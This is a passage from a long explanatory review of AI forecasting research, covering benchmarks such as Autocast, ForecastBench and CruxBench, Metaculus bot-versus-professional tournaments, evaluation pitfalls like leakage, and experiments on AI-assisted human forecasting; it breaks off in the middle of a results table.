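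FiD Temporal's calibration error was only 17%, a large improvement over FiD Static. The main results table doesn't show this because the two models' combined scores were almost the same. Training on the crowd's changing forecasts seems to have brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, which matters a great deal to someone deciding how far to trust it.

Calibration is harder for numerical questions, because the answer might be as small as 3 or as large as 300 million. Autocast had fewer than 1,000 numerical questions for training, so Zou and colleagues also released IntervalQA, a set of more than 30,000 non-forecasting questions with numerical answers, taken from existing trivia, mathematics and reading tests. The model gives ranges at several levels of confidence, and its 80% ranges should contain the right answer 80% of the time. The test checks this separately for small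 and large answers, so that ranges far too wide for small numbers can't offset ranges too narrow for large ones. The calibration error fell from 19.1% for the smallest model to 13.5% for the largest, and the typical range became much narrower.

### A $625,000 competition

The Autocast competition opened on 14 September 2022. The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised $625,000 in prizes, including $100,000 for a warm-up round that would end on 10 February 2023. The same issue advertised a contest to detect backdoors in models, with $50,000 in prizes, less than a twelfth of the amount advertised for forecasting.

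Some people who followed forecasting closely were puzzled that the contest was labeled as safety work. The Forecasting Newsletter (2022) reported the prizes and said the contest might have something to do with AI safety, "but I'm not really seeing it".

The prize funding soon became uncertain. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with the FTX Future Fund, a donor to AI safety work. On 31 December, a forum user, hrosspet (2022), asked in *Source of funding* whether the prize money was connected to FTX. The organisers replied in January that they were waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and that the Center for AI Safety would pay for the "125K round" if the foundation declined. Four months after the launch, the organisers were promising only a fifth of the advertised prizes. They added that Open Philanthropy might prefer to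 turn the contest into a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

The timetable was also confusing. In another thread, *Competition deadline changed?*, hrosspet (2022) complained that the end of the warm-up round had moved from February to 16 June without an announcement on the forum. The official page (Autocast, 2022) listed 17 April as the end of the competition. People did try to enter. In *submission*, a thread started by aditiprerna (2022), someone reported on 24 February that the site kept rejecting their file, then worked out how to fix it.

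The organisers don't appear to have published a list of entrants or winners. Forecasting researchers later wrote that no system in the competition came close to human performance. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 year-end review, in *AISN #28*, celebrated that year's backdoor-detection contest, which had drawn over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, but didn't mention the Autocast competition. The omission is only weak evidence that the competition was unsuccessful, since the review covered only highlights, but a successful contest with prizes this large would probably have been included.

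It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the difficulty of the problem, because doubtful funding and a moving deadline would make a contest on any subject unattractive.

### Better search, and the missing updates

Research on the benchmark continued elsewhere. Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023), in *AutoCast++*, concentrated on finding better articles. Most of them worked at Borealis AI, a Canadian research laboratory. They kept the basic design of FiD Static and changed what it read:

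1. BM25 finds 50 articles.
2. GPT-3 rates each article's relevance to the question from 0 to 4, several times over, and the system averages the ratings.
3. The system multiplies this average by a weight for the article's date. The weight is higher for the stages of a question at which human forecasters' accuracy had typically risen fastest, which tended to be near the end.
4. GPT-3 summarises the ten highest-scoring articles, and the forecasting model reads the summaries.

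The largest version got 67.9% of true/false questions and 44.1% of multiple-choice questions right, with a numerical error of 19.8%. Its combined score under Autocast's formula was 46.1, which closed about an eighth of the gap between FiD Static and the crowd. The paper's headline figure, a 48% improvement on multiple-choice questions, is for the smallest models, and the improvement for the largest was 23%.

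Relevance ratings and summaries accounted for most of the gain. Adding just these two to the smallest FiD Static model raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 42.1%, compared with 43.8% for Yan and colleagues' full system. A training method that used the human forecasts made almost no difference once the other improvements were in place.

One of their examples makes it doubtful how much of this was forecasting. The question was how many Atlantic hurricanes would reach Category 4 or above between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The improved search found a 29 November article reviewing the season that named two Category 5 hurricanes, Dorian and Lorenzo, and two was the correct answer. This wasn't leakage under Autocast's rules, because the article appeared before the question closed, but someone who read it carefully would need hardly any foresight to answer correctly. A benchmark could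 discourage this by requiring every forecast a month before the question closes.

Zou and colleagues had called Autocast a "living dataset" and said they would periodically add new questions. AutoCast++ appeared more than a year later with the same number of training and test questions of each type as in 2022, and the test set still ended in mid-2022. The project's GitHub page links to a "latest version" of the dataset but lists no releases. Perhaps Zou and colleagues did update the dataset, and Yan and colleagues chose the original for comparison.

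Because the benchmark lacked new questions, its answers might have been in the training data of newer language models. Yan and colleagues therefore avoided using those models as forecasters, and were still improving T5, a model from 2019, when far more capable models were available.

### Pivotal events and rare disasters

One goal of the agenda was to find out whether a system could predict pivotal historical events using only earlier information. Autocast provided a way to test this but applied it only to a short, recent period. The test year included one such event, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Zou and colleagues reported results by broad category, with no separate score for pivotal events. A system could therefore fail to predict the invasion and still score well by answering routine economic questions correctly.

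Testing forecasts from earlier periods would be much harder. Autocast's news begins in 2016, so it can't test the paper's example of forecasting the Soviet Union's future from 1980. That test would need a large archive of earlier news and a language model trained on nothing written after 1980. There would also be no crowd forecasts to compare with the model's. Researchers could use predictions that newspapers and intelligence agencies made at the time, but many of those didn't include probabilities.

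Autocast also didn't resolve the objection that a benchmark for rare, extreme events needs decades of data. If all 390 or so distinct true/false test questions had been about disasters with a 1% chance of happening, about four of the disasters would have occurred. A forecaster who always said 1% and one who always said 0% would have had the same accuracy. The Brier score would have favoured the first, but by too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

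Questions from a single year are also far from independent, because many depend on the same few events. The category that includes COVID-19 rose from 12.6% of the training questions to 28.2% of the test questions, and Zou and colleagues thought the pandemic might explain the increase. A system's accuracy on hundreds of questions about one pandemic is weak evidence of how well it would foresee the next one.

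Zou and colleagues accepted much of this in an appendix on existential risk. They thought forecasting was useful mainly for events with a probability between about 5% and 95%, and they quoted Taleb and Tetlock's point that nobody had designed a tournament to judge probabilities below 1%. They also worried that leaders might treat a 3% chance as no chance, or put off a decision until the forecast became more certain, by which time prevention could be more expensive or impossible.

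In the appendix, the authors rank forecasting below the strand's other proposal. They think refining a probability by a few percentage points is worth far less than noticing a danger that everyone has ignored, such as a possibility that people implicitly treat as a one in ten million chance when it may really be one in ten. Autocast did not test whether a model could notice such dangers. Its creators built a benchmark for the proposal they considered less valuable, probably because tournaments had already supplied thousands of forecasting questions with answers.

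## How well do AI systems forecast now, and who builds them?

As of December 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least on the short-term questions used in tournaments. In the summer 2026 season of Metaculus's tournament for forecasting bots, a team of human professionals finished ahead by a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the professionals won easily. Much of the work now comes from start-ups, trading firms and researchers who see forecasting as a test of machine intelligence.

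### Search, reason, aggregate

Many current systems follow a design from early 2024. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Danny Halawi, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues built a system around GPT-4 that worked in three stages:

1. GPT-4 turned the question into search queries, and the system fetched news articles from before the forecast date, dropped the irrelevant ones and summarised the rest.
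2. GPT-4 read the summaries, weighed reasons for and against the event, and gave a probability. It did this several times with different instructions.
3. The system combined these probabilities into a single forecast.

On about 900 questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Guessing would score 0.25, so the system closed about 70% of the gap between guessing and the crowd.

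Newer models forecast better with simpler setups. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and gave them short summaries of recent news. The models' training data ended before the questions opened, and the average question resolved 38 days after the forecast. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135. The much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.274, which is worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

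Lu wrote that the best models "ostensibly surpass the human crowd". The word "ostensibly" is justified, because the crowd's score of 0.149 came from Halawi's paper, which used different questions. Lu also mentions a human score of 0.121 from a third set of questions, and o3 did worse than that. Lu's other main finding, that the models did significantly worse than experts, is better supported, because experts paid by Metaculus had answered 198 of the same questions.

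The wording of the request also affected accuracy. When Lu asked o3 to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, its score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run forecasting tournaments for bots since 2024. Developers enter bots that forecast new questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The answers can't leak because the events haven't happened yet, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

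Metaculus compares the two teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave an 80% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots would score about −20 for giving it 65% and −1.25 for giving it 79%.

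| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), and the earlier intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer interval is an estimate based on Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935.

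The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck. But the summer comparison used only about a hundred questions, too few to show that the two teams are equally good. Either could be ahead by about 6 points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 80% and giving it 75%.

In the spring season, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

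Compared individually, the human forecasters look stronger than the bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten. Wilson also found that combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten.

A bot's quality depends on the language model and the scaffold, the program that guides the model through searching, reasoning and checking. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give each model some news and the same short instructions. At least one of these had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. The best of them used GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

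Metaculus estimated in 2025 that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander put the lead of specialised systems at about six months in November 2026, and expected general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top humans by the end of the year.

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called Laertes was in the lead.

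That leaderboard appears in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the answer, but bots did hold five of the top ten places that day.

### Superforecasters and the market price

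ForecastBench is the only major benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, regularly collects forecasts on new questions and scores them as the answers arrive. Each round has 500 questions of two kinds:

- 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and conflict deaths
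- 250 market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters did better, with a score of 0.081. The median forecast of the general public had fallen from second place to twenty-second in a year. The Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

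AI systems likely reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the start-up Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system of known origin had been before.

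"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because almost any two forecasters are indistinguishable on a test with few questions. The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Cassi's system answered different questions two years later.

To compare forecasters across different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score from each forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis by a pseudonymous writer with public code, gives the numbers. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003:

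0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

Cassi's figure was −0.0220, which is better by 0.0047, but the confidence interval for Cassi alone runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026 when superforecasters still led, raised further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to find fault, but some of its points are strong. The superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure and without teams, although earlier research had found that forecasters do better in teams. AI developers have also had two years to study the sources and templates behind the dataset questions.

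In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, hardly test political judgement.

The most serious objection is that a model can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. Forecasters are given a price with each of these questions, and it is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar is roughly a 36% forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and on 26 of 122 questions they were identical.

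Dominus calculated how well a pure copier would score. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026 and use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On this scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
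| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |

The Institute's own runs were barely better than guessing when they weren't given a price, and less accurate than the price itself when they were. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it by enough to rule out luck across that many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat it significantly when tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

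This makes the claim of parity more believable for Cassi, because a system that only copied the market price couldn't have scored that well, but it undermines any claim that AI systems in general have caught up. It also matters for the 2021 agenda's purpose, because a cabinet facing a secret or sudden crisis will have no market price to start from. However, the superforecasters had the price too, so this benchmark doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

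Good Judgment also described a *Financial Times* test of an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed heavy reliance on market prices.

### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

On 8 September 2024, two years before these results, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had built a superhuman forecaster. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) presents FiveThirtyNine, a bot that combined GPT-4o with web search, and reports that it did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that superhuman forecasting was 15 or 20 years away.

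The evidence was a test of the bot on 177 Metaculus events whose outcomes were already known, such as whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. The bot's web searches had a date limit.

Critics objected to the date limit first. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the forum version of the announcement, knew of no search engine with a truly reliable date filter. A page from March may have a sidebar that links to news from May. Search engines also drop old pages, so a high share of the pages that pass a filter may have the wrong date. A single later headline about an Israeli attack would let a bot report the event instead of forecasting it.

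Halawi then tested the system himself and reported that it did worse on other questions. This is stronger evidence against the original result than the complaints about search, because it applies whatever the reason for the worse performance.

The test was also small. Judging from Lu's standard errors, a Brier score from 177 questions would have a standard error of about 0.015, half the gap between Halawi's system and the crowd. Comparing a bot and a crowd on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but a bot said to do "just as well as the crowd" could still be better or worse.

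FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published four days after the announcement, argued that this paper and three others had presented their results carelessly and misled the public. FutureSearch disclosed that it sells AI forecasting and that much of its work would be obsolete if such simple systems were superhuman.

Metaculus's live tournament that same quarter supports the critics. A team of the ten best bots lost to the Pros by 11.3 points, which makes it hard to believe that a fairly simple GPT-4o bot had already passed human experts. The result doesn't directly refute the Center's claim, because FiveThirtyNine wasn't on the team and the Pros are better than most experienced forecasters. The forum version also included a much weaker claim: "We do not think AI forecasting is overall subhuman."

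### Other ways to fool oneself

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation problems into two groups. One is leakage, and the other is that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting.

Some leakage comes from how test questions are selected rather than from search. A test set made in 2026 from every question that has already resolved might include "Will this volcano erupt before 2040?" If the volcano hadn't erupted, the question would still be open and wouldn't be in the set. A forecaster who noticed the distant deadline could therefore answer "yes" without knowing anything about the volcano.

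Unequal timing can also decide a contest between a bot and a crowd. If the crowd's forecast is from Monday and the bot's is from Friday, the bot has four extra days of news and may even have read the crowd's forecast.

Questions about the same story, like Autocast's many questions on the pandemic, make a test look larger than it is. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions in 50 groups of ten, and that a forecaster's errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The test is then only as informative as

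500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135

independent questions.

Easy questions hide real differences between forecasters. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Nearly everyone scores well on those, so differences in forecasters' scores come mostly from the other half.

The most careful retrospective claim that an AI system matches superforecasters is probably the one for the AIA Forecaster, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Its Brier score was 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own research, Metaculus praised the developers' report above similar ones but didn't accept that it had ruled out leakage or luck. The developers also ran a live test, but it had only 64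 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters.

### Getting machines to write the questions

Live tests avoid most leakage, but they need a constant supply of new questions. People write these slowly, and programs that generate them from data series tend to produce many similar ones. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, all at FutureSearch, used AI agents for the whole job:

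1. They collected 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500 share index.
2. An agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, 14,073 in all.
3. Another agent rewrote each question with exact rules for deciding the answer.
4. Further agents checked that the question was worth asking, that it was unambiguous and that an AI agent would be able to find the answer. The system discarded any question without top marks on all three, and then removed duplicates.
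5. Months later, three agents looked up the answer to each of the remaining 1,499 questions. If they disagreed, a fourth agent from another company's model family also gave a verdict.

Good Judgment had complained that AI-written questions rely on data that doesn't exist and have ambiguous rules, and the FutureSearch team saw similar failures in early versions. The team therefore generated far more rough questions than it needed and kept only about a tenth of them.

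An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, which suggests that about 4% of all the questions have none. The historical rate on Metaculus is about 8%. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. In a separate review of 149 questions, forecasters accepted about three quarters, and most of the rest were too trivial or dull to be useful.

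Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score among the main models, 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro also looked up most of the answers used for scoring, which might have helped it if it made the same mistakes there as in its forecasts. The effect is probably small, because the sample of 100 contained only two wrong yes/no answers.

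The method also eases the problem that made Autocast outdated. The FutureSearch team saved the research from October 2025 and gave it to models that came out later, so they could compare old and new models on the same evidence. This works only until newer models' training data includes the answers, but the agents can then write another set of questions. The questions still cluster around particular news stories, though, and 182 of them were about the war in Gaza or Iran's nuclear programme.

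### Conditional forecasts, AI progress and the limits of prediction

Nearly all these results are for questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" A cabinet choosing between two policies needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each policy, and there is much less evidence on how well AI systems make these. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts in about late 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to a year later thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

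Even a good conditional forecast may not show a leader what a policy would cause. If governments usually send the navy only when war is already likely, the chance of war when they send it will be high, even if sending it makes war less likely.

Nobody can rerun history to check, but the Institute has found a partial substitute in Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, play it many times, and compare the results with a model's predictions. International politics is more complicated than Freeciv, but these experiments could at least show whether models confuse the two kinds of question.

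AI progress is another subject that forecasters predict poorly, and the one on which Hendrycks and Woodside, in 2022, most hoped for better forecasts. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One surprise at 5% wouldn't mean much, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters are missing something.

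It is also unclear how much further forecasters can improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of fears about superintelligence, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance. In the formula for the expected Brier score, this limit is the term q(1 − q), which no forecaster can remove.

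The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they fit steady improvement just as well, since bots would have to match the best humans before surpassing them. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027. If the bots stop improving at about the level of the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right.

### Who builds forecasters, and why

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety gave reasons for building forecasting bots that were close to the agenda's. *AI forecasting bots incoming* compares the bots to Wikipedia and to Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. It suggests that they could improve decisions and public debate, warn of severe risks and restrain people with extreme views by acting as a neutral third party. It gives a large role to ordinary chatbot users, whereas the agenda concentrated on leaders and command centres.

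Metaculus wants to measure how bots compare with the best human forecasters and with each other, and its tournaments offer $175,000 a year in prizes. It also gives entrants free use of language models, donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Start-ups build many of the strongest systems. Cassi AI, Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch each rank near the top of recent contests or sell forecasts to the public. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that colds and similar infections would halve in the United States by 2040. Its system used 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7% in five minutes. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that any of the estimates is right.

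Some founders say their systems make money by trading. One told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the accounts are true, they don't show that the bots forecast better than the best humans, because a bot can look for mispriced bets on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find one.

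Some people in the industry came from AI safety or governance. Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, worked on extreme risks from AI at Google DeepMind and wrote a doctoral thesis on AI governance. The concerns behind the agenda may therefore have influenced a commercial product, even if its customers want it for other purposes.

Other researchers value forecasting as a measure of AI itself. Bosse and colleagues call it a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence", and mention better decisions as another benefit. "Ungameable" is too strong, because many entries on ForecastBench resemble the market price. But a benchmark about the future appeals to people who test models because nobody can have trained on the answers.

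This way of thinking was prominent at *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a workshop held in Seoul in July 2026 at ICML, one of the leading machine learning conferences. The organisers describe forecasting as "a core capability of general-purpose AI systems" and present it as part of the search for the next frontier in AI capabilities. In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors had proposed forecasting as a way to help institutions avoid disastrous decisions.

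The announced topics include the design of forecasting agents, evaluation, reasoning, search, scoring rules and prediction markets. They also include theories of decision-making and the effects of AI forecasting on society, but the announcement doesn't mention political leaders, crises or crucial considerations. The invited speakers included researchers from Kalshi and Bridgewater.

The two communities still overlap. Shevlane and Philip Tetlock were also invited speakers, and the 2021 agenda had cited Tetlock's warning about yes-or-no forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute helped organise the workshop. Someone at the workshop could easily have been working on a tool that suited the 2021 agenda, but the organisers gave a different reason for building such tools.

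## Can AI raise overlooked considerations and help groups decide?

AI systems can produce long lists of sensible questions, but researchers still lack a good test of whether those lists include the most important ones. In experiments, AI help has improved some forecasts and group decisions and worsened others, partly because people often follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Government bodies have funded and tried such tools, but there appears to be no public evidence that the tools improved a government's decisions.

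### Why a good question is hard to score

Researchers can check an AI's forecasts about past events against what happened, but they have no list of correct answers for checking the crucial considerations it raises. They could try to write one, but they might miss the best considerations themselves.

A question's value also depends on whether the answer could change the decision. In the invented drone crisis, the considerations tool generated the question of whether anybody had ordered the drone to fire. The answer wouldn't help the ministers if they would demand an apology either way. If it did change their minds, nobody could see how the course they abandoned would have turned out.

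A partial solution is to measure how far the answer would move a forecast. Suppose the ministers put the chance of an attack at 20% and think a malfunction and a deliberate order equally likely. Learning that the drone malfunctioned would lower their forecast to 5%, and learning of an order would raise it to 35%. The value of information is the expected fall in uncertainty:

H(20%) − ½H(5%) − ½H(35%) = 0.722 − 0.143 − 0.467 = 0.112 bits

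Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. An answer that removed all doubt about the attack would provide 0.722 bits of information.

This calculation needs a forecast for each possible answer, and only one answer turns out to be true. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, found a way round the problem. They score the shift from the old forecast p to the new forecast r:

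r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

In the drone example, the shift is 0.136 bits for a malfunction and 0.088 for an order. The average is 0.112, the same as the value of information. The score for a single question is partly luck, because it depends on which answer came true. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the scores estimate how informative a model's questions are, and nobody has to guess what the forecast would have been if the other answer had come true.

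### Testing questions against market prices

Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They call a sub-question whose answer should move the main forecast a "crux". The test had three steps:

1. A model read the main question and up to ten news articles, then proposed one crux that events would probably settle within a 30-day window.
2. Another AI system looked up the answer and when it became known.
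3. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after that moment.

| Moment at which the price shift was measured | Average shift (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift in the window, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |
| When Claude Opus 4.6's crux resolved | 0.016 | to 57% |
| When GPT-3.5 Turbo's crux resolved | 0.009 | to 56% |
| Chosen at random | 0.007 | to 55% |

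Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but its questions were only slightly more informative than waiting for a random hour. Two other models also beat random timing significantly, though the significance tests didn't correct for trying eight models. All these models are well behind the best models of December 2026. Scores correlated closely with general ability, so newer models probably ask better questions, but the test used past events, so it couldn't include models that might have read about them.

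The scores are also sensitive to wording, so similar questions can score very differently. One main question was whether anyone would return the stolen Louvre jewels by the end of 2025. Claude's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the DeepSeek model's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits.

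A larger limitation is that a market exists only for questions somebody has already thought to bet on. CruxBench can reward a model for finding an informative clue about a recession, but not for noticing a danger that has no market. It also measures changes in belief, and a question can change a forecast a lot without affecting what anyone should do.

Models are also poor at predicting what their own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) gave a small model scouting reports on 59 college basketball games and asked it which factual questions its forecasts would differ on. They then had it generate nine forecasts per game and compared every pair. For one game, the model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts differed on such things as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted and actual lists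 overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had randomly shuffled the items between them.

An official who wants to know what an AI system's advice depends on should run the system many times and compare the answers. This is affordable, but it shows only where the answers differ, so it misses any danger that every run overlooks. The 2021 agenda proposed such tools mainly to find overlooked dangers.

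### Ratings and lists

Another approach is to ask people which questions are good. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected nearly 5,000 questions about 220 passages of argument from political debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers rated 61% of the questions useful, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the passage. The raters agreed only moderately (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

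AI models were poor replacements for human raters. When they applied the same guidelines directly, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.57 when it only had to match each new question to one that people had already rated. But about 35% of new questions had no match, and some of those were useful, so this kind of test works worst for questions nobody has asked before. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better judges.

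*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares human and AI lists more directly. Across 100 moral cases and 11 models, it counts 5,748 considerations that only the models raised and 2,542 that only people raised. That is roughly five per case for each model, against two for the human side. The cases were those where people seemed to have contributed the most new material, so the comparison, if anything, favours people.

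This is decent evidence that a person and a model can each add to the other's list. It is weak evidence about crucial considerations, because trivial and decisive points count equally.

### From a forecast to a decision

Even a perfect forecast doesn't tell anyone what to do. Suppose a mayor must decide whether to evacuate a town that may flood. If an unnecessary evacuation costs c and failing to evacuate before a flood costs m, evacuating is better when the chance of a flood is above

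c/(c + m)

If a missed flood is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the mayor should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 5%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Two advisers who agree that the chance is 10% can therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about how much worse a missed flood is than a false alarm.

Language models also have such thresholds, usually unstated. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that capable models all ranked patients well by urgency but differed in how they weighed one kind of error against another. The models responded consistently when the researchers stated their priorities in ordinary language. A government could state its priorities in the same way, although ministers may be reluctant to specify how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one war.

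Training can also help. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes tests that changed the stakes but kept the evidence fixed. A coherent model should keep the same probability and change only its decision. Fine-tuning made models substantially better at this, and taught them to recognise when they didn't know enough about the stakes to decide.

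Some researchers have put models in charge of simulated crises instead. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) describes early attempts as mixed. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found systematic differences between models. It suggests that simulations could become a powerful tool for studying escalation if researchers can establish where models do and don't reason like human strategists.

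These simulations measure what a model would choose, but the agenda's question was whether a model could help a human leader choose. Testing that would require war games with human players, and *The Prompt War* (2025) points out that nobody can run those often enough to isolate causes. The paper's own experiment instead gave a model short written scenarios about a military intervention, varied seven factors and ran each scenario 100 times.

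### Forecasting with an assistant

The best-known experiment on human forecasters with AI help is by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six numbers, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

- GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to forecast like a superforecaster
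- GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates
- an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all

| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
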